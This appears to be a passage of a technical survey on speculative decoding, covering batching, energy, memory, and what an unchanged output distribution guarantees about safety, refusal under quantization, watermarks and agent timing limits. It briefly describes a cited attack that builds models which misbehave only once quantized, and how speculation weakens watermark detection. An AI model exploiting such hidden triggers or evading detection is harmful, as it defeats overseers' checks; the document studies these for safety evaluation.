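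*AgentSpec* (2026) found an earlier crossover. When a coding agent ran on an 8-billion-parameter model in vLLM, a newer version of EAGLE made a single request more than 2.5 times as fast, but speculation became slower than ordinary decoding once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. In *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025), however, Llama 3.1 8B had a greater speedup at large batch sizes than at small ones, though the speedup for the far larger Llama 4 Maverick shrank as expected. Long conversations also help preserve the speedup in large batches, because users share the model's weights but each has a separate cache, and the time spent reading those caches from memory continues to limit decoding speed.

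An operator can't freely choose a favorable batch size. As *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) notes, the serving software sets it according to how many requests arrive, yet most published evaluations use a batch size of 1. Their results apply to a quiet server, but the saving tends to be smallest at busy times, when capacity is scarce.

Better draft models can recover some of the loss. In *Breaking Entropy Bounds*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained the draft heads of Alibaba's Qwen models to minimize the total variation distance from the target, the quantity that determines the acceptance rate. Developers usually train draft heads to minimize other measures of error, which affect this distance only indirectly. Acceptance rates were as high as 95%, and throughput rose by up to 25% over heads trained in the usual way. The team also used the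 heads in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model generates large numbers of responses, and report that the whole process ran up to 1.8 times as fast.

### Energy

Speculative decoding can save energy despite doing more arithmetic, because reading memory uses far more energy than arithmetic. *Only Accepted Tokens Count* (Ma, Afzal et al., 2026) cites figures for a recent Nvidia chip of 93 picojoules to read a byte and 0.5 for a 16-bit operation. Generating a token normally requires reading two bytes and doing two operations per weight, which uses about 187 picojoules. In the example with α = 0.8 and γ = 5, the energy for reading falls to about 50 picojoules per weight and the energy for arithmetic rises from 1 to 1.6, a saving of 72%. This estimate leaves out the draft model and the power the chip uses while it waits.

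Ma and colleagues measured the actual saving on H100 and H200 chips, for 11 models and five ways of drafting. For one request at a time, the best drafting method for each model saved between 15% and 77% of the energy used in generation, with a median of 54%. At a batch size of 64 the best method still saved between 15% and 52%. Their results for Google's Gemma 4 31B, on a coding task, show how speculation compares with batching:

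| Gemma 4 31B | Energy per token (joules) | Time between a user's tokens (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| One request, ordinary decoding | 12.65 | 33.2 |
| One request, speculative decoding | 2.91 | 7.8 |
| 64 requests, ordinary decoding | 0.52 | 56.6 |
| 64 requests, speculative decoding | 0.25 | 28.9 |

Batching alone cuts the energy per token by a factor of 24, far more than speculation does, but each user waits longer. Using both cuts it by a factor of 50, and each user still gets text slightly faster than a single user would with ordinary decoding. An operator who only wants to save energy should therefore enlarge the batch first, as Ma and colleagues recommend.

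A poor choice of drafting method wastes energy. One method had the target check 16 tokens per request, but on a 4-billion-parameter model at large batch sizes, the target accepted fewer than three of them. The method stopped saving energy at a batch size between 16 and 32 on the H100, and at 16 on the H200. The H200 has faster memory and about the same arithmetic speed, so less of its arithmetic capacity sits idle. With mixture-of-experts models, checking several tokens also means reading more weights, because each token may need different parts of the model. On these models, drafting by copying earlier text used more energy than it saved, even for a single request.

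Energy savings also depend on the kind of text being generated. A draft model for a coding system cut energy use by 51% on code at a batch size of 64, but on conversation the target model accepted at most about half as many tokens per round, and the system used more energy than it did without speculation. The measurements cover only short prompts and greedy decoding, and they exclude the energy used by the host processor and cooling.

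### Why the target's work limits the saving

The target model has to score every token the system outputs, however good the draft is. A round scores γ + 1 positions and outputs at most γ + 1 tokens, so the target's arithmetic per output token can't fall below that of ordinary decoding. Even a perfect draft that required no computation would only lower the 1.63 in the example to 1. Reducing it further requires a smaller target model, such as a pruned or distilled one.

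Liu and colleagues found that the target model's checking took 42% to 95% of the running time, with the highest shares for large models and large batches. They also simulated an ideal system that never drafts more tokens than the target will accept. For code editing with a batch size of 1, its speedup was 2.75, compared with 2.1 for the best fixed draft length. Ma and colleagues estimate that halving the energy used by a draft model that proposes whole blocks at once would save at most 12% of the total.

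More hardware can still increase speed. *Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports generation almost five times as fast as ordinary decoding on average, and predicts further gains from using more GPUs for drafting. These gains are also largest for small batches.

### The memory requirement

The draft model's weights add little to the memory that a large target model needs. In the systems that Liu and colleagues examined, a 1-billion-parameter draft model added 1.8% to the memory for the weights of Llama 3 70B, and a 0.6-billion-parameter one added 7.3% for Qwen3-8B. Draft heads added 1.4% and 4.9% for the same two targets. Drafting by copying earlier text needs no extra weights.

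The draft model also needs its own key–value cache, which can take more memory than its weights. For Qwen3-8B, adding the draft model raised the total cache from 144 to 256 kibibytes per token. A response of 32,768 tokens then needs 8 gibibytes of cache instead of 4.5. The extra 3.5 gibibytes for a single user is three times the size of the draft model's weights. A server with limited memory can therefore handle fewer users at once, which reduces the benefit of batching.

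These add to the memory needed for the target model, which speculative decoding does not reduce. A 140-gigabyte model still takes up 140 gigabytes when a draft model writes most of its tokens. A laptop with 18 gigabytes of memory could in principle read that model's weights from disk for every pass. At 5 gigabytes per second, each pass would take 28 seconds, so even with 3.69 tokens per pass the user would wait almost eight seconds for each token.

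A device too small for the original model therefore can't usefully run the scheme by itself. Its owner can compress the target model until it fits, as *Lossless but Not Free* did by storing its 7-billion-parameter model at about 4 bits per weight. The output is then guaranteed to be faithful only to the compressed model. To guarantee faithfulness to the original, the device needs another machine that can hold the original model and check the drafts.

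## What an unchanged output distribution guarantees about safety

If two systems have the same distribution over responses to a prompt, any given kind of response is equally likely from both. Let U be the unsafe set, meaning the complete responses to a prompt x that count as unsafe. The probability of an unsafe response is the sum of the probabilities of the members of U:

P(U | x) = Σ p(y | x), summed over all responses y in U

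Lossless speculative decoding leaves each term as it was under the target model, so the sum is also unchanged. This holds whatever U contains, including instructions for a weapon, advice that would ruin the user, and kinds of harm that nobody has yet defined.

If the output distribution is unchanged, the speculative system gives every set of responses the same probability as the target model does, on every prompt. This includes jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) invented after release, so an attacker who sees only the text has the same chance of success against the speculative system as against the target model alone. A benchmark can't guarantee this. It might show that a compressed model refuses harmful requests as often as the original, but that result covers only refusals, and only on the prompts tested.

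The equality also holds for anything that depends only on the response, such as its harmfulness score or whether a filter blocks it.

### How test results carry over

Suppose a developer draws 1,000 responses from the original model, each to a fresh prompt of one kind, and finds none unsafe. With 95% confidence, the model's unsafe rate for prompts of that kind is below about 0.3%. If the speculative system uses the original model as its target, the same bound holds for that system at the same confidence, without new tests.

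A second round of tests on the speculative system would still give slightly different counts of unsafe responses. If the true unsafe rate is 1%, a run of 1,000 responses contains ten unsafe ones on average, and two such runs often differ by four or five. A gap of that size between the original and speculative systems does not indicate a fault. At temperature zero there are no random draws, so in exact arithmetic the two systems produce identical text.

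The tests must use the deployed system's sampling settings, which are part of p. If the test prompts differ from what users ask, the results will be equally misleading for both systems, and the guarantee can't correct for that.

### Conversations and tools

The argument extends to an assistant that talks with a user over many turns, or an agent that runs programs and reads the results. Let hₜ be everything written before turn t, yₜ the model's text in that turn, and oₜ what comes back, such as a user's reply or a program's output. The probability of a whole transcript is a product over the turns:

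P(transcript) = Πₜ p(yₜ | hₜ) · e(oₜ | hₜ, yₜ)

Here e describes how the surroundings react. Speculative decoding preserves the first factor in every turn. If e also stays the same, so does the distribution over transcripts, and so does the probability that an agent deletes a database at its fortieth step or talks a user into revealing a password. The surroundings can be random or hostile, or can be another AI system, as long as they react only to the tokens and not to their timing.

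Speculative decoding is meant to change that timing, so the condition can easily fail. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) gives the example of a video game in which Mario keeps running toward an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. A test that pauses the game while the model responds hides the effect of a slow decision. *ROAR* (2026) tested agents in multiplayer shooting games, and every model scored lower on average when the game didn't wait. As the time between moves shrank, the agents' shots missed more often and their opponents' shots hit more often. A faster agent would presumably do better in such games. Faster reactions could make an agent safer or more dangerous, because they may help it avoid accidents but also cause deliberate harm.

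Whether speculative decoding can change a model's behavior depends on whether its environment advances by seconds or by tokens. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) uses the game Frogger, in which a frog has to dodge traffic. The same reasoning saves the frog if the game waits, but is cut off before it reaches a move if the game advances after a fixed number of tokens. Speculative decoding doesn't change the distribution of outcomes under a token limit, since the tokens up to the cutoff have the same distribution however fast they arrive. If the game advanced after a fixed number of seconds, a faster system would get further in its reasoning before the game moved on.

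Many safety measures depend on elapsed time. Suppose a developer gives an agent one hour to attempt a dangerous task and it fails. If the deployed agent generates text 2.5 times as fast and spends most of its time generating, it can do in one hour what would have taken the tested agent up to two and a half hours. If a human supervisor needs ten seconds to stop the agent, the faster agent will take more actions in that time. A tool that reports the time of day can also cause the tested and deployed systems to behave differently. Developers can avoid most of these problems by setting limits in tokens or steps, or by testing at the speed of the deployed system.

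### Relative and absolute safety

An unchanged output distribution guarantees only that the speculative system's outputs are as safe as the target model's. If the target complies with 2% of harmful requests, so does the speculative system. It also has the same biases, is equally vulnerable to each jailbreak, and responds the same way to any hidden trigger. To conclude that a deployment is safe, a developer needs separate evidence that the target model is safe. By the theorem, that evidence also applies to the speculative system.

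A more cautious draft model doesn't make the output safer. Even if the draft in the three-token example always proposes "refuse", the tokens that replace rejected proposals bring the compliance rate back to the target's 2%. Because the draft's caution or recklessness has no effect on the output distribution, an operator who wants safer behavior has to change the target or give up exactness.

The theorem also covers only the rate of unsafe responses, not their number. A service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day and complies with 2% of them produces 2,000 harmful responses a day. If faster responses attract three times as many requests of every kind, it produces 6,000.

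The guarantee refers to the target model actually used, which may itself be quantized. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports safety benchmarks for a system whose target was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model quantized to 4 bits. The system refused about 84% of a set of harmful prompts. At best, that figure describes the quantized target, and Kadadekar tested neither that model nor the unquantized one on its own.

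### Timing and repeatability

The theorem guarantees that each text has the same probability as under the target model, but it doesn't cover what else an observer can see. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag et al., 2024) showed that an outside observer can infer information about private text from patterns of speculation. A system can therefore match the target's distribution exactly and still leak more private information than the target would on its own.

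An unchanged output distribution does not guarantee speed either. *Speedbumps* (2026) studies how an adversary can make speculative decoding less efficient. The slowdown for a single request is limited because each round produces at least one token, even if the target rejects the whole draft. With five-token drafts and a draft model that takes 5% of the target's time per pass, rejecting every draft would make generation take 25% longer than ordinary decoding if the hardware had spare compute. But the target would do six times the usual arithmetic, and a busy server might not have the capacity for that.

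The theorem also doesn't guarantee repeatability. Programs usually derive their random numbers from a seed, a starting value that lets someone repeat a run exactly. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) points out that if a developer updates the draft model, the same seed can produce different text even though the distribution hasn't changed. A tester who recorded a dangerous response and its seed might then be unable to reproduce it.

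Daliri and colleagues' remedy is to share random numbers between the two models, which also protects against misreported draft probabilities. The output then depends only on the seed, the context and the target model. Sharing random numbers lowers the acceptance rate in some cases. If the total variation distance between the two next-token distributions is TV, the scheme accepts a draft with probability at least (1 − TV)/(1 + TV), compared with 1 − TV for the ordinary test. At a distance of 0.30, these probabilities are 0.54 and 0.70. No scheme of this kind has a better worst case, but Daliri and colleagues found that its acceptance rate on real text was close to that of the ordinary test.

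Complete independence is harder to achieve with several drafts per position. *List-Level Distribution Coupling with Applications to Speculative Decoding and Lossy Compression* explains that the software would have to keep matching the target model's tokens to drafts it has already rejected. The paper therefore also offers a weaker form of independence, in which the output may depend on the drafted text.

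### Watermarks

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that someone with a secret key can detect. AI companies use watermarks to identify text their models wrote. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all have text watermarks, and that the European Union's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content.

In one common watermarking design, the software uses a secret key and the last few tokens of the text to compute a number Rᵥ between 0 and 1 for every token v in the vocabulary. It then outputs the token with the smallest −ln(Rᵥ)/p(v), where p(v) is the token's normal probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still appears with probability p(v), so a reader without the key can't see the watermark. The detector recomputes the numbers and adds up −ln(1 − Rᵥ) for the tokens in the text.

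Ordinary text scores 1 per token on average. Watermarked text scores 1.5 on average where the model chose between two equally likely tokens. Over 200 such tokens, the totals would be about 200 and 300, a gap of seven standard deviations. Watermarked and ordinary text can therefore have the same distribution and still be easy to tell apart with the key, because the watermark lies in the relationship between the tokens and the random numbers used to choose them.

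Speculative decoding can weaken that link. The acceptance step normally uses a fresh random number unrelated to the key, and replacement tokens come from a different distribution than drafted ones. Hu and Huang (2024), in *Inevitable Trade-off between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency for Language Models*, proved that no scheme can always keep both the watermark's full strength and the highest possible acceptance rate. By their definition, a watermark keeps its full strength only if each token, for a given key, has exactly the distribution the watermark prescribes.

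In *Improving the Trade-off Between Watermark Strength and Speculative Sampling Efficiency*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced this all-or-nothing definition with a measure of how strongly the tokens depend on the key-derived numbers. The measure is highest when those numbers fully determine every token. They also derived the random number in the acceptance step from the key, which leaves no other source of randomness. By their measure, the watermark keeps its full strength, and the acceptance rate stays at 1 − TV. The numbers used for drafting, testing and replacing tokens remain independent of one another, so the output still follows the target's distribution when averaged over keys.

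The result doesn't guarantee that the watermark is easy to detect, because the detector has only the finished text, which doesn't show which tokens were drafts. Sander and colleagues at Meta measured the effect using a target model of 9 billion parameters and a draft model of 0.8 billion. They set the detectors to flag one unmarked text in 1,000 and compared the watermarks at equal diversity of output. With Google's SynthID-Text, detectors caught 89% of 200-token responses without speculation and 50% with it. The rate fell from 89% to 67% for OpenAI's textGrain, and from 91% to 89% for Meta's new method. In all these runs, the output distribution and the number of tokens per round were the same as without a watermark. Meta's researchers set up the competing methods themselves and had to rewrite textGrain, whose code isn't public, so the deployed versions may do better.

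Much of the loss came from the last token of each round, usually a replacement. These tokens made up 37% of the text. The software drew them with a second key, and when the detector checked them against the first key, the one used for the draft, they scored 0.84 on average, below the 1 expected of unmarked text. The score was low because a replacement is a token the draft model did not choose, so its number under the draft's key tends to be low. Meta's method chooses the last token by continuing from the same key-derived numbers, after subtracting what the draft's choice used up, and these tokens score 1.34. *Watermarkable Multi-Draft Speculative Sampling via Poisson Processes* (2026) proposes another way to preserve the watermark, which also works with several drafts.

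Watermarks can also change what happens when a user tries the same prompt repeatedly. If the key alone determines every token, the same prompt gets the same response each time. Suppose that 2% of responses to a prompt are unsafe. With independent draws, a user who tries 100 times has an 87% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response. With a fixed key, the chance is 2%, because all 100 responses are identical. The distribution for a single attempt, averaged over keys, is the same in both cases. To preserve the distribution over repeated attempts too, the system needs fresh random numbers for each attempt, which speculative decoding without a watermark normally has.

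### Why nearly equal is much weaker than equal

Lossy compression doesn't leave the distribution unchanged, but one might hope to show that the change is small. If the total variation distance between two models' distributions over whole responses is at most 0.01, then

P_compressed(U) ≤ P_original(U) + 0.01

For common faults, this is a useful limit. For rare ones it allows an enormous increase:

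| Unsafe rate of the original | Highest rate allowed at a distance of 0.01 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.1 times |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 times |
| 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 101 times |
| 0.000001 | 0.010001 | about 10,000 times |

At the limit in the third row, a million responses would include about 10,100 unsafe ones instead of 100. A compressed model reaches this limit if it moves 0.01 of probability from harmless responses to unsafe ones. The distance could be the same if the model had changed only the wording of harmless answers, so it can't be used to tell which change occurred.

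If testers know what to look for, they can often tell which has happened. At an unsafe rate of 0.0101, about 300 responses are enough for a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe response. But testing can't show which has happened for kinds of harm that nobody has defined, and the margins in common use are wide. Kadadekar, for instance, compared speculative with ordinary decoding and treated refusal rates as equivalent if they were within 3 percentage points of each other. By itself, a margin that wide would allow a rate of 0.0001 to rise about 300-fold.

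Even if the distance between the models is small on average over prompts, it can be large on a few prompts, and an attacker would look for those. For example, an average distance of 0.01 could mean that the models differ slightly on every prompt, or that they agree on 99% of prompts and have no response in common on the remaining 1%.

Making the distance small enough is hard. Guaranteeing that an unsafe rate of 0.0001 at most doubles requires a distance of no more than 0.0001 over whole responses. The distances at each position can add up, so for a 500-token response, a guarantee based on them would require an average of 0.0000002 per token. A draft model with a very high acceptance rate of 95% has an average distance of 0.05, which is 250,000 times as large. If that model ran alone, its closeness to the target would guarantee almost nothing about rare events.

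Limiting the risk of rare events requires a ratio bound, which caps the factor by which any event's probability can grow. With a factor of 2, an unsafe rate of 0.0001 could rise to at most 0.0002, and a rate of 0.000001 to at most 0.000002. Lossless speculative decoding satisfies the strictest possible ratio bound, a factor of 1.

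## Lossy compression and the role a compressed model can play

Quantization and pruning come with no ratio bound, and the common methods aren't designed to provide one. They are designed to keep a model's internal numbers, or its predictions on ordinary text, close to the original's. Even when they succeed, what the model refuses can change a lot. A deployment that includes a compressed model can still have an exact guarantee, but only if the compressed model proposes tokens and the original checks them.

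### What compression methods optimize

The simplest form of quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value on a grid. At 4 bits the grid has sixteen values, and a group of perhaps 64 weights shares a scale that sets the grid's spacing and an offset that sets its position. Storing the scales and offsets brings the total to about 4.5 bits per weight. Removing a bit doubles the spacing, which roughly quadruples the average squared error.

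More careful methods take account of what the weights do. A layer of the model multiplies its inputs X by a matrix of weights W. GPTQ, a widely used method, runs calibration text through the model to collect typical inputs, then looks for rounded weights Ŵ that keep the layer's output error small:

layer error = ‖WX − ŴX‖²

AWQ, another common method, rescales the most influential weights before rounding so that they lose less precision. Some pruning methods minimize the same layer error while requiring a given share of the weights to be zero. The crudest pruning methods remove the weights closest to zero.

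Developers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a sample of text. To compute perplexity, they average −ln(probability) over the tokens, using the probability the model gave each one, and take the exponential of that average, which is in nats.

The layer error counts errors in all directions equally, but refusal is more sensitive to some directions than to others. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) draws on earlier findings that refusal depends largely on a single direction in the model's internal state. If that state consists of 4,096 numbers, an error spread evenly over all directions has 1/64 of its length along each one. An error of the same length that lies wholly along the refusal direction therefore has 64 times the effect on refusal, but the same layer error. Calibration text also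 contains few harmful requests, so errors on those inputs add little to the layer error.

Perplexity can miss a change in refusal because it averages over all tokens, while the first few tokens usually determine whether a model refuses. Suppose the original model opens its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time and the compressed model does so 50% of the time. On a 200-token refusal, the change at the first token adds ln(0.99/0.50) = 0.68 nats to the loss, or 0.0034 nats per token. If one text in 1,000 in the sample is such a refusal, the average loss rises by 0.0000034 nats per token, which is too small to notice.

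A small average increase in loss limits how much the compressed model's behavior can differ from the original's, but the bound is too loose to be useful. On text sampled from the original model, the expected increase in nats is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the two models, and by Pinsker's inequality the total variation distance between them is at most √(KL/2). An increase of 0.005 nats per token adds up to 0.64 nats over a 128-token response, so the distance between the models' distributions over responses could be as large as 0.57. This bound also applies only on average over prompts like those in the sample.

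Deliberate attacks show that the rounding method itself guarantees little about how the compressed model will behave. Egashira and colleagues (2024), whose work Kaya cites, constructed models that behave well at full precision but misbehave once quantized. The attack works even if the person who quantizes the model doesn't know about it.

### Refusal after compression

In the first broad study, *Decoding Compressed Trust* (2024), Hong and colleagues rated compressed models on eight aspects of trustworthiness. They found moderate quantization largely harmless, according to a summary in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026). *Accuracy Is Not All You Need* (Dutta and colleagues, 2024) showed that quantization changes many of a model's individual answers while its overall accuracy stays flat. *The Vulnerability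 Window* (2026) reports an extreme case in a reward model, which scores other models' responses. Rounding its weights to 4 bits reversed 3.99% of its preferences but moved its accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, because the harmful and helpful reversals almost canceled out.

Recent studies disagree on how much quantization changes refusal and in which direction. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports the largest losses. It compared 51 versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters, using tests that included harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark. Of the 11 versions quantized to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ, seven refused 12 to 68 percentage points less often than the original models, while a standard score for text quality fell by less than two points or rose. By contrast, refusal rates changed by less than 3 percentage points, as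 judged by a language model, in all six versions that used Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format for running models on personal computers.

A second AI judge gave the same label as the first in 90% of cases, and all the large losses remained, but no human checked the labels. In the worst case, a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B, the quality score rose by more than 8 points as refusals collapsed. Rounding alone seems unlikely to improve a model that much, so some other difference between the test runs may have contributed.

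Kaya found smaller changes, in opposite directions, in tests of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. In one test, which used 400 jailbreak prompts, standard 4-bit rounding reduced Llama 3.2 3B's compliance from 45.0% to 34.8%. The model also refused more harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. In the other test, Kaya started each reply with eight tokens of compliance, taken from a copy of the same model whose tendency to refuse had been removed, and let the model continue. Here Qwen2.5 3B's rate of harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. By Kaya's own labels for a sample of the replies, the rise was 19 points, with a margin of error of about 14. Qwen3 4B showed no significant change in either test, and neither did the 8-bit version of any model after correction for multiple comparisons.

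Kaya then replaced the rounding errors in the two affected models with random errors of the same size. Over six random versions of each model, the average change in compliance was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the estimated effect, and halving or doubling them changed it almost in proportion. The direction of the shift therefore came from the pattern of rounding errors, which differs between quantization methods. For example, AWQ reproduced the shift in Qwen2.5 but not in Llama, and Q4_K_M reproduced neither.

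The same experiment shows that a perplexity check can miss changes in behavior. With errors half the normal size, Llama lost only 0.005 nats per token on ordinary replies but complied with 5.8 percentage points fewer jailbreaks. Conversely, Qwen2.5 lost nearly twice as many nats with a 4-bit format called MXFP4 as with standard rounding, yet MXFP4 left its behavior in the eight-token test unchanged.

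Studies disagree partly because researchers identify refusals in different ways. Abbas and colleagues gave the 520 AdvBench requests to eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. At 4 bits, four of the models refused significantly less often, by up to 18.5 points, and none refused significantly more often. At 8 bits, only one model changed significantly, and it refused more. The average drop in refusals at 4 bits was 4.7 points by a keyword search, but the average rise in harmful compliance was only 2.6 points after calibration against labels from two human annotators. An earlier version of the keyword search had found just a third of the refusals in the annotated sample, which deliberately included difficult cases. One family of models wrote its refusals with a curly apostrophe that the keyword list didn't contain.

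According to Abbas and colleagues, Prasad and Pal (2026) found that standard 4-bit quantization had little effect on safety in most models, and that sampling temperature had a larger effect. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared four quantization methods on Llama and Mistral models and found that none was consistently the best at 4 bits.

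One reason for such mixed results may be that rounding flips a decision only if the disturbance it causes exceeds the margin by which the model preferred its original choice. If the disturbance is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ, a decision with a margin of 3σ flips about 0.1% of the time, and one with a margin of σ/2 flips about 31% of the time. *QuantiBias* (2026) suggests this is why its models still refused openly harmful requests at low precision while the bias in their open-ended answers grew. The explanation is incomplete, since Kaya's results show that the pattern of errors matters as well as their size. But it suggests that a compressed model can pass a test of blatant requests even if its behavior has changed on subtler ones, where the margins are narrow.

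All these studies used small models, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. They do show that a compressed version's bit count and increase in perplexity aren't enough to tell whether it has become less safe. An 8-bit version is the better choice where memory allows, but each version needs to be compared with the original.

### Served alone, as a draft, or as a verifier

Suppose an operator has a 70-billion-parameter model and a 4-bit copy of it. Serving the copy alone reduces the weights from 140 to about 35 gigabytes and can make generation up to four times as fast. The output then follows the copy's distribution, and the operator knows only what tests on the copy have shown about its safety.

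If the copy drafts tokens and the original checks them, the output follows the original's distribution exactly. Rounding may have destroyed the copy's tendency to refuse, but the only effect is that the original rejects more drafts. The operator must now hold both models, about 175 gigabytes of weights, and gives up some of the copy's speed. A 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the original's time per token, so even if the original accepts 95% of the tested tokens, the speedup formula gives at most about 2.5, reached with nine tokens per draft. A much smaller draft model can do better despite a lower acceptance rate. With 80% acceptance and a twentieth of the target's time per pass, the speedup was 2.95.

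The compressed copy can also act as the target model and check drafts from a model that needs even less compute. The proof still applies, but it guarantees faithfulness to the copy rather than the original model.

| Use of the 4-bit copy | Output follows | Weights in memory | Guarantee relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Served alone | the copy | 35 GB | none |
| Draft for the original | the original | 175 GB | exact |
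| Verifier for a cheaper draft | the copy | 35 GB plus any draft model | none |

#### QSpec: two modes of one quantized model

*QSPEC* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses one set of 4-bit weights for both drafting and checking. The two phases differ in the precision of the activations, the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text. When drafting, the software rounds the activations to 4 bits too, so the chip can use its fast low-precision arithmetic. When checking, it keeps them at 16 bits and overwrites the draft's cache entries with the more accurate ones. The system therefore needs no second model or cache. Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding, so a drafted token passes if both modes rank it first.

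Their accuracy results for Llama 3 8B show which losses the check repairs:

| Version | School math (%) | Programming (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 16-bit | 76.2 | 53.0 |
| 4-bit weights, 16-bit activations (the verifier) | 73.4 | 52.4 |
| QSpec | 73.4 | 52.4 |
| 4-bit weights and activations (the draft) | 54.7 | 31.7 |

QSpec recovers all the quality lost to 4-bit activations but none of the quality lost to 4-bit weights. Zhao and colleagues are comparing QSpec with its verifier, which also uses 4-bit weights, when they describe the method as free of quality degradation.

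QSpec's speedup also depends on the baseline. It ran up to 1.64 times as fast as the verifier alone, but in the same software the verifier was slower than the original, uncompressed model. With eight requests at a time on the math problems, the original 8-billion-parameter model produced 189 tokens per second, the verifier 156 and QSpec 223. With 32 requests at a time on one set of chat prompts, the original produced 820 and QSpec 799. In these tests, QSpec's more reliable advantage over the original was that it needed less memory.

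As described, QSpec replaces a rejected token with a draw from the verifier's full distribution. Under greedy decoding this makes no difference, because the replacement is always the verifier's top token. With sampling, the software would have to draw from the residual distribution instead, or the output would not follow even the quantized model's distribution.

#### Quasar: an 8-bit verifier

In *Quasar*, Huang and Wen (2026) use a target model with 8-bit weights and activations, which halves the data read on each checking pass, and draft by copying earlier text. They report that Qwen3-8B ran 1.28 times as fast as with ordinary decoding, compared with 1.18 times when a 16-bit target checked copied drafts. They state that the output is, in theory, identical to that of the 8-bit verifier running alone, so the acceptance step they call lossless preserves the 8-bit model's output, not the original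 model's. The 8-bit model's benchmark scores differed from the original's by 2.9% on average and by 4.5% on a set of competition math problems, though they call the speedup a "free lunch". The benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, math and programming, and none measured refusal.

The acceptance figures also suggest that the 8-bit model behaves differently from the original. On school math problems with greedy decoding, the system produced 1.47 tokens per pass with the original as the target and 1.66 with the 8-bit version. Huang and Wen take these figures as evidence that quantization preserved enough precision. But if the 8-bit model had always chosen the same top token as the original, it would have written the same text and, with the same drafting settings, accepted the same number of copied tokens. If the settings were the same, the increase means that the 8-bit model wrote different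 text, perhaps with more repetition.

#### Choosing the reference model

A claim that a system is lossless is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the model whose output the system preserves. For safety, that should be the model the developer tested. If a developer compresses a model and then runs the full set of safety tests on the compressed version, that version becomes the reference. Methods such as QSpec and Quasar can then speed it up without weakening the test results, even if the uncompressed model would have behaved differently.

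This solution is difficult to apply because there are too many versions to spend months evaluating each one. Kaya notes that third parties often make the 4-bit copies that people run on phones and laptops, using a single command for each. The results with AWQ and Q4_K_M show that versions with similar numbers of bits can behave differently, so testing one doesn't show how another will behave.

### Acceptance rate as a measure of compression damage

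When a compressed model drafts tokens for its original, the share of tested tokens that are rejected estimates the average total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions. This gives the operator a continuous measurement of how much compression has changed the model.

Suppose the original accepts 9,500 of 10,000 tested tokens, which puts the average distance at 0.05. Hoeffding's inequality limits the error of such an estimate if the n tests are independent:

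Pr(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2n), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 tests. With 95% confidence, the average distance is therefore between about 0.036 and 0.064. Narrowing the margin to ±0.001 would take about 1.8 million tests.

Tests on successive tokens are not independent, because tokens in the same response share a prompt and a topic. If the 10,000 tests come from 50 responses with 200 tests each, a cautious operator should count each response as one observation, which widens the margin to ±0.19. Testing one token from each of 10,000 unrelated conversations would bring it back to ±0.014. The dependence matters only for conclusions about other traffic. A version of the inequality for dependent sequences gives ±0.014 in either case for the average distance in the contexts tested.

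An operator can also record the exact distance between the two distributions at each position instead of counting passes, because the software already has both distributions for every test. This removes the noise that the random test adds, but not the variation between contexts.

With greedy decoding, the acceptance rate measures how often the two models rank the same token first, which total variation distance doesn't always reflect. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the copy reverses them, the distance is only 0.02, but the original always rejects the copy's choice. In practice, the rejection rate stays close to the distance. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models. The rate at which the top token changed was typically about 1.05 times the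 total variation distance. The distance measured on fixed text also predicted greedy acceptance in vLLM with an average error of 1.1% to 2.4%.

Felicio's results support using total variation distance to compare compressed models. When two compressors, tested on different models and texts, differed by at least 10% in how many top tokens they changed, Kullback–Leibler divergence gave the more damaging one the better score in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for total variation distance. A low acceptance rate can also reveal severe damage. When Huang and Wen drafted with a copy of Qwen3 with half its layers removed and no retraining, the system produced only 1.03 tokens per pass, so the original model rejected nearly every draft.

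#### Why a good average is not enough

A high acceptance rate is much weaker evidence that a compressed model is safe than a low rate is that compression has damaged it. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 asks for help with something seriously harmful, and that on those prompts the compressed model and the original have no tokens in common. If responses are of similar length, this disagreement raises the average distance by at most 0.0001, less than a hundredth of the margin of error with 10,000 tests.

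Compression may also do more damage on unusual inputs. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) studied quantization in a small model that makes decisions in a single pass instead of writing text. On the family of inputs the model was designed for, 4% of its decisions had narrow margins, compared with 59% on public test sets, and the same rounding flipped more decisions on the public sets. Chat models may differ, but if they follow the same pattern, compression could do more damage on jailbreak prompts, which are deliberately unusual.

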